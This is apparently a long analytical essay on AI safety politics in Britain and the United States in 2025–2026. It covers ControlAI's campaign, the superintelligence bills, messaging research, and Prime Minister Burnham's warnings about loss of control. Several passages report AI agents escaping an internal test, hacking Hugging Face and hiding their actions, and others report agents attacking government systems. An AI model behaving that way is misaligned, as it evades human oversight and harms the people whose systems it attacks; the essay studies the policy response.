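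The campaign does mention growth. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quotes its statement that specialised AIs "boost growth, innovation, and public services" but that superintelligent ones would endanger security. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

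ControlAI reassures lawmakers that they can ban one kind of AI and keep the benefits of the rest. This differs from the adoption argument because ControlAI doesn't claim that safety produces growth. Lawmakers can do what it proposes only if someone can distinguish the two kinds of AI. General-purpose models make that difficult, because a model that helps a chemist today may be a step towards the system ControlAI wants to ban.

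### Soares's case against softened messages

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks many of his allies are too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written in 2025 before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that softening the message makes it less convincing as well as less honest.

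One of Soares's reasons is that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. If an advocate seems embarrassed to mention extinction, officials will treat it as an embarrassing idea. Soares recalls a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

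The other reason is that a mild proposal makes a grave warning look insincere. Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand tougher rules. He describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. That understates it, since the bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. But he reasonably asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would ask for safety reports. He thinks politicians such as JD Vance looked for another motive and concluded that big companies were trying to keep out competitors.

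A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from its veto, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares admits that the veto fits both views.

Soares relies more on the reception of the book. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Praising a book also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. ControlAI's signatures are better evidence for his view, because serving politicians signed a statement that used the word "extinction".

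By 2026 some American politicians were speaking more openly about catastrophe. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable that April where members discussed existential fears. They also worried about chatbots handling government data and about AI-made pornography, so officials who are ready to discuss catastrophe may still spend much of their time on other concerns.

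### The case for language officials already accept

Some readers accepted part of Soares's advice. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed, but saw this mostly as a matter of personal confidence, which doesn't require treating the danger as obvious. Officials who don't find it obvious may resent the suggestion that they should, and they can find well-informed people who put the risk at around 1 per cent.

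A more practical reply is that officials can only do what their job and their government allow. A junior minister can't ban superintelligence but may be able to protect a laboratory's budget. AISI's £240 million came from the government's money for AI and growth, though the growth argument may not be what secured it. The campaign for a ban has no comparable funding.

Using familiar language is also not necessarily dishonest. Jess Whittlestone's version of the tactic requires that a policy actually serve the second goal, and someone who worries about both fraud and extinction can talk to a police minister about fraud without hiding anything.

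An advocate who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it will seem strange asking for annual reports, and Soares is right that people will notice. But someone who sees a 5 per cent risk, and thinks good testing would remove most of it, can sincerely ask for testing. Soares's argument is strongest against people who hold the first view but talk as if they held the second.

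### The superintelligence bill

ControlAI's supporters first raised the subject in Parliament on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government in the Lords whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel also proposed an amendment that could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

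PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued that Britain had to prepare for the possibility that AI's creators couldn't reliably control it. On 8 September, after the summer's attack on Hugging Face, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can override or get around the people in charge. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed* reports that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. The bill also provides for monitoring and restricting work that might lead to such a system, presumably because a regulator can't test a system that nobody has built yet. That part could affect ordinary AI companies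 the most, depending on which models count as precursors.

Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. Even the direct approach used language that politicians already knew, though from arguments about security and sovereignty instead of growth.

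The government rejected the bill the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not consider the bill the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The demand for a ban may have made these measures look moderate, which would be an indirect success for the campaigners, but ministers may have been planning them anyway.

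Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties.

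Zac Goldsmith, one of the signatories, also asked the government what it was discussing with other countries. Lord Wood of Anfield answered for the Foreign Office on 28 September. He first mentioned AI's potential to drive growth, then acknowledged "serious risks" and said that Britain would keep regulating most AI "at the point of use" through existing regulators, according to UK Parliament's website. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software but does little about superintelligence, because the campaigners fear that people will lose control of such a system before any regulator sees it in use.

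Parliament set the bill's second reading for 13 November. MLex notes in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) that backbenchers' bills rarely become law without the government's help, and that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel's bill succeeded in drawing attention. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that the Commons chamber would hold its first debate on the subject on 19 November, three years after the Bletchley Park summit. Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

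ControlAI isn't responsible for all of this attention, because the summer's incidents would have alarmed politicians anyway. Its most plausible contribution is that more than 100 lawmakers had already heard the argument when the incidents happened, and one of them soon had a bill ready.

### Binding standards for the United States

ControlAI has also been briefing members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and says it has helped citizens send them more than 195,000 messages. It refuses to support policies that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres, even though one would be popular with many voters.

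On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to call for a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This definition is much wider than Sobel's, and a court might well decide that some models on sale in 2026 already met the bill's definition. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to get far in a Republican-majority Congress.

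A broader coalition asked for less. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), the group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They wanted three things in any federal law on AI:

- binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government and not by the companies
- compulsory, independent audits
- freedom for the states to go further than Congress

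The signatories based their case on danger, writing that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and citing the summer's incidents, whistleblowers' accounts and national security. They did not claim that standards would increase adoption or growth. They mentioned innovation once, conceding that American laboratories lead the world in it but saying these laboratories still "cannot be trusted" to set the rules.

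The signatories wrote about trust differently from ministers in their speeches. They accused AI companies of breaking the public's trust and concluded that government should take over setting standards.

In 2025 ARI praised the research promises in a White House plan devoted to growth, and a year later it was warning of existential risk. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also signed the letter, although it asks for audits and MIRI wants an international halt. Soares might be a little suspicious of that combination, but the signatories called these measures a minimum and stated the danger plainly.

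The coalition also had good timing. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called the test behind it "reckless". Anthropic's Dario Amodei was also asking for mandatory outside testing that month, so a senator could hear much the same request from a company and its critics.

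### Experiments on wording

Advocates on both sides mostly rely on anecdotes about what persuades politicians. The best experiment on legislators and AI dates from late 2021, before ChatGPT. For *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. Each received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information and some only introduced the think tank. Half emphasised technological competition and half emphasised ethics. One of the ethics stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

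The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on further material, and registration and attendance at a webinar. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices responded to the plain email, about 13 would respond to the expert information or the story. The economic message did as well as the ethical one in both parties.

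This is modest evidence against the idea that lawmakers will listen only to talk of growth. But none of the emails warned of catastrophe, and a click shows interest, which can differ from support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

Researchers have tested warnings of catastrophe on the public, and the results are discouraging for Soares. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth.

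In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends using both kinds of message, starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face attack, and ending with catastrophe. That order appealed to all four groups, but the groups were small and heard a planned sequence, so the results can't show how much each part contributed.

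The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes another approach, in which American voters judged anonymous quotations from well-known people. The institute randomised the order so that no quotation had the advantage of always coming first. But the quotations differ in many ways besides their subject, so a popular one may just be better written.

ControlAI's success is compatible with the poor results of extinction warnings in message tests. An MP in a 45-minute meeting can ask questions and look through a list of famous signatories, while a survey respondent only reads a few lines, so the tests are a better guide to advertisements than to briefings.

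A randomised test of economic, security and catastrophic wording on British MPs would be difficult because there are only 650 of them. If researchers sent each version to about 216 MPs and one in ten replied, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 2.9 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. With 7,300 US state legislators split three ways and the same reply rate, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points, which makes the United States a better place to run the test.

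### What signatures and polls can't show

About one in twenty members of the two Houses of Parliament signed the letter to Burnham. Most of them risked little by signing. Peers don't face elections, former ministers no longer control budgets, and nobody had to say what they would give up for a ban, such as tax revenue, investment or good relations with Washington. It's also unclear whether they would still support a ban if their party leaders ordered them to vote against it.

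Fewer lawmakers backed the more specific request. More than 125 had backed the general campaign by July, but just over 70 asked for the bill in September. The gap may be partly because the general campaign also recruited members of the devolved legislatures, who could not sign as MPs or peers.

ControlAI also shows lawmakers polls, including one by YouGov in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Such answers don't show how much people care about the issue. Jain's *NEW POLL* reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten put other issues first. A politician who ignored their concern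 about AI would probably have lost few votes.

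## Britain's return to warnings about loss of control in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had been Britain's prime minister for four months, warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not be sure of controlling. For most of the previous two years, ministers had presented AI safety mainly as a way to increase AI adoption. Burnham's government still talked about adoption and growth, but it had also begun to call public safety a duty in its own right. It had not produced the law on frontier AI that Labour promised in 2024.

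### A new government and runaway agents

Burnham became prime minister in the week of 20 July. Writing for the Carnegie think tank that week, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to have difficulty balancing domestic priorities with growing international tension. Burnham kept Kanishka Narayan as AI minister. Narayan had given evidence as a minister on 8 July, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Burnham also gave Narayan a seat in cabinet, probably straight away, since Narayan's official cabinet portrait dates from July.

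That month OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. They also took steps to hide what they were doing, as Rough notes in *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. The British government responded by announcing a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. In September and early October the press reported that agents from American companies had carried out or attempted cyber-attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, according to Breese in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

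Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, accusing AI companies of failing to "act responsibly". He wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the post had 175 million views by the end of the month. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10 per cent. Outsiders can't easily check Coxon's claim about what people in the companies believed, but his warning almost certainly reached more people than anything AISI has published.

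The government at first reacted with restraint. On 8 September it turned down Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The next day Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

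Narayan went a little further at Labour's conference at the end of the month. He told Fortune that people should take worried laboratory staff seriously, and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" because countries also had to build up their defences. But he was more concerned about cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that go beyond their instructions than about a threat to human existence. He thought the "logical loops" needed to get from one to the other were "quite significant and severe".

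AISI meanwhile lost its early access to new models. In June a minister had told the Lords that AISI was among the very few bodies that got both Mythos and Fable early (Parallel Parliament). In September the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI had no legal right to the models, so the British government could only ask for access to be restored.

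### Growth and duty in the October documents

On 12 October Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London and the government announced a set of measures. He began with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The state then appointed inspectors, only four at first. He concluded that when a new technology shifts power in society, the state must protect the people "who bear the costs".

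This argument differs from the one Narayan made in February, just after the summit in India, when he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI "only if people adopt it with trust" (UK Parliament). The government sent inspectors into the mills because it owed the children protection, even if that cost the mill owners money, and not to make the public more confident about cotton.

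In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan called keeping the country safe "our first responsibility" and the safety of the public "a non-negotiable priority". In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) had described the safety and security of the British people as the government's "overriding priority".

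The press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), mentions growth and adoption more often. It announced that the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses. It said this would reduce risk in the short term and "support longer-term adoption across the public sector". The government also wanted to use AI for "good growth and reindustrialisation", and described its measures as first steps towards seizing AI's potential while being resilient to its risks.

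The adoption argument is reasonable for the cyber programme, since a department whose systems are secure can use more AI with less worry. But in the same release Narayan told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The argument fits badly with this advice, because a company that follows it will sell less, and its customers will use less AI, at least for a time. Narayan accepted that safety can conflict with adoption and said that safety should come first.

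Narayan couldn't make anyone follow it. The inspectors of 1833 had a law to enforce and the right to enter mills, whereas AISI has neither. He also defined safety very broadly. He said the responsibility began with "new social harms", and gave as examples a social media ban for under-16s and a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. A government could work hard at a duty this broad and still do little about catastrophic risk.

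### Loss of control in a cyber security bill

The most specific proposal on loss of control concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and the firms that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and face tougher fines for neglecting security.

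The Cabinet Office said it would "explore" strengthening parts of the Bill and the wider rules to protect hospitals and utilities from new AI risks, including loss of control. It also planned to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and to work out with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident might unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

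These rules mostly apply to the possible victims of an attack. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and shuts down the appointments system of a hospital in Leeds. The hospital would have to report the attack within a day, and might be fined if its defences were poor. The company that ran the test would not break the Bill's rules for essential services by letting the agent escape.

The same limit applies to near misses. If the company catches its agent an hour after the escape, before it reaches any hospital, only the company knows what happened, so a duty to report near misses would be most useful if it applied to developers. The Cabinet Office did not say who would have to report, but it planned to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". That phrase suggests it was thinking at least partly of hospitals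 and utilities.

Using this Bill still has practical advantages. It was already before Parliament, so ministers could add provisions on AI agents much sooner than they could pass a separate law. The EU's duties for the most capable models similarly became law as a late addition to a bill about other risks. Better defences would also help against an attack, whether a person or an AI started it.

The Cabinet Office used "loss of control" loosely, for any case "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", even if people regain control within hours. This is sensible for a reporting rule, because people can learn from small escapes how to prevent large ones.

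### AISI's letter

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, and whether it could reach recursive self-improvement with no human involvement.

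Their main conclusion, about which they "remain highly uncertain", was that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" and that the harm could be significant. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

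Some of the evidence came from AISI's own tests. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling in under five months by February 2026, down from about eight, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months makes tasks about 2.8 times as long in a year, while doubling every five months makes them about 5.3 times as long.

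These figures suggest that AI has improved faster than forecasts based on AISI's 2025 tests predicted. But they are about hacking, so they don't show that AI is close to running its own research. A model might get much better at cyber tasks because its developer trained it on more of them.

Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the letter's closing warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, a government that waits for clear evidence will act late. The warning doesn't establish how much a government should do beforehand, because precautions that would be a small burden compared with a catastrophe might still be a waste if the acceleration never comes. But the warning is a good argument for giving inspectors access to the companies now, since that would shorten the delay between the acceleration and the evidence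 for it.

### Burnham's evidence to MPs

Burnham appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) begins with a cyber-attack three days earlier on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The department had taken services offline as a precaution, payments were continuing, and there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data.

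Byrne then asked about AI companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham read out two passages from AISI's letter and asked MPs to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He said he did not want to alarm anyone, and that AI could do a great deal for health research and productivity.

Burnham was nevertheless less cautious than AISI. The directors had called it highly uncertain whether AI could improve itself without people, but he said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He also told MPs that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes these words to the letter, but the transcript shows them as Burnham's own comment, made between two quotations from the letter.

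He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may be because victims have become more likely to look for signs of AI and report them. The attack on the pensions department, like most of these attacks, was apparently a case of people misusing AI. Better cyber defences would help against such misuse, but would not show whether anyone could control a system that improves itself.

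Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office said its purpose was to unlock the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely", so growth was still an aim. It also said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is more than eight times AISI's annual budget, but the government gave no breakdown, and most of the money could go on ordinary cyber security.

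Burnham announced only one change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a commitment to review whether its rules should cover government services. Recent events at the pensions department had shown why they might need to. He did not say what had happened to the idea, raised in October, of using the Bill to guard against loss of control.

### The plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States for 2027. In September Burnham promised a "new global code to capture its benefits whilst being clear-eyed about its risks". By the end of November he was calling the planned agreement a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he had proposed four principles for it:

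- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts verify that developers are managing the risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
- **AI for good:** developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

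The principle that developers may build only systems people can control is much more demanding than it looks. AISI had just told Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, so under this principle developers could not build such systems unless the techniques improved. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, and none of the four principles limits the use of AI to build better AI, the danger he had come to warn about.

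The principles on transparency and independent checks are easier to put into practice. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed placing evaluators inside the companies. But Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Someone would have to decide what a company may keep secret, and a voluntary agreement would probably leave that decision to the company.

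Stan cites reports that the White House had already told other G20 countries it wanted them to be "hands off" about writing global rules. Burnham seemed to have this in mind when he called his principles guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text it disliked. The easiest way to win its agreement would be to leave out duties for companies, as governments had done at the New Delhi summit.

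Timing is also a problem, because the G20's leaders won't meet in Britain until November 2027. At the rate AISI measured in February, the cyber tasks AI can complete alone could by then be more than five times as long as when AISI wrote its letter. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long. AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

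### The law that Labour promised

British governments had been discussing binding rules for almost three years. In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its response to a consultation on its AI white paper. The government still preferred to rely on existing regulators and voluntary cooperation, but it accepted that every country would need legislation once the risks were better understood. It also outlined binding requirements that it might later place on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems.

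Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July contained a similar commitment. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the new government began drafting a bill to deal with frontier AI's risks to public safety while supporting its plans for growth. Ministers were still promising the law in January 2025, but they never introduced it.

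The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to make rules on AI safety. Rough explains that the power mainly concerns illegal material made with AI, and that ministers had not used it by October.

Ritchie argued that Burnham should deliver the manifesto promise because the case for it had become stronger. In 2024 that case relied heavily on what AI might do one day. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software weaknesses, and the chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event.

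At Labour's conference in September, however, Narayan claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer needs permission to train a model on other people's work, but training without it usually risks a lawsuit from the owners rather than a criminal charge. A rich company could also buy the licences. The shortage of data centres wasn't a ban either, and the government was trying to fix the shortage by setting up AI Growth Zones.

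A better reason to doubt the value of a British law is that the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China. Britain can't easily control what those companies do at home. It could set conditions for selling their models in Britain, as the EU does, but these would have no effect on an agent that escapes before it goes on sale.

Two weeks later, in the October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". This doesn't contradict his remark at the conference, because he could still decide that no new law was necessary. But it seems unlikely that he would have given that speech if he thought copyright law had solved the problem.

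MPs then put more pressure on the government. On 13 October Byrne's committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, and then de Zoete and senior officials. The committee announced its inquiry the next day in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), in which Byrne said that AI companies could not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

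*Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, states that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It identifies ten gaps. For example, the government has no legal power to examine a model or stop its release, developers don't have to report incidents, and the law does too little to protect whistleblowers or control how companies use unreleased models internally.

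The MPs based their case for binding rules on the adoption argument. They wrote that Britain must spread AI through its economy to benefit from it, that this "will not happen if AI is not trusted", and that the recent incidents had damaged trust. The claim that adoption depends on trust is too strong, since British firms have taken up AI quickly even though many people say they distrust it. Ministers had mostly used the same argument to justify research and voluntary tests, whereas the MPs used it to ask for a power to halt releases.

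In early December 2026 Britain still had no law for frontier developers, and the measures Burnham announced on 30 November did not include one. Ministers had not formally abandoned the manifesto promise. In September Narayan had told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Why the warnings returned

Ministers had never entirely stopped mentioning loss of control. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in 2025 that risks might come from AI models themselves. In 2026 the warnings became more prominent, and the prime minister began to make them, presenting them as a reason for an international agreement. Possible causes of this change are the expertise AISI had kept, the incidents, the campaigners, and the change of prime minister.

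AISI's expertise best explains what Burnham said. He took his account of recursive self-improvement from AISI's letter, and a government without such a body would have had to rely on the companies for that account. He credited Sunak with creating AISI. AISI also kept its expertise despite changes of staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project, had moved to an organisation called Resolution by October, according to the witness list for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

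But AISI had been studying loss of control since 2023, so its expertise doesn't explain why the warnings returned in late 2026. Leung said in May that the speed of AI compared with that of governments kept her up at night (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). She was advising Starmer at the time, and no warning like Burnham's followed. The letter can't have started Burnham's intervention either, because it is dated Sunday 29 November and he had already questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of AI on the Saturday. AISI had also been advising him in the days before, so the letter probably put in writing what he had already heard.

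The incidents explain the timing of the October measures much better. The Cabinet Office proposed near-miss reporting and a plan for emergencies involving agents after agents escaped and attacked other people's systems that summer. Earlier official warnings were mostly about human attackers. For example, in *AI cyber threats*, an April letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise.

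The incidents explain less about Burnham's November speech. The attack on the pensions department came three days before he spoke and made his audience more attentive, but people using AI had carried it out. No incident had shown an AI system improving itself without human help. Two months before the attack, Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency.

The order of events in September suggests that the campaigners may have influenced Burnham. Sobel introduced his bill on the 8th, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham on the 11th to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and at the end of the month he promised to do so. Coxon's resignation, which was not part of ControlAI's campaign, drew attention to the same fear in the same weeks. Sobel was also on the committee that heard Burnham's evidence in November.

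However, the government rejected what the campaigners most wanted, and Narayan openly doubted the risk of extinction nearly three weeks after Sobel's bill. The campaigners probably helped to put AI on the G20 agenda and made it harder for ministers to say nothing, but there is little sign that they persuaded ministers to share their view of the danger.

Burnham's arrival explains the AI minister's seat in cabinet and the new cabinet committee, because only a prime minister can make those decisions. It explains the warnings less well, because he seems to have said little about loss of control in his first weeks, and he later called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office. Narayan, who kept the same job, also changed his language, from trust and adoption in February to a non-negotiable duty in October. That could be because he had a new boss, but the incidents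 also happened between those months. Nobody can know whether Starmer would have given the same warning after the same events that summer.

The incidents and AISI's evidence account for most of the change, because the incidents made ministers pay attention and AISI told them what to worry about. Burnham also named the AI companies as a source. He told MPs that his intervention had come from conversations with AISI, other leaders and the main laboratories, and that even people in the laboratories were "becoming worried that things are accelerating". Their worry is good evidence, because they see new models first and voicing it could cost them money. But they also have views on which rules would suit them, and as long as AISI depends on their goodwill for access, the government has few ways to check what they say.
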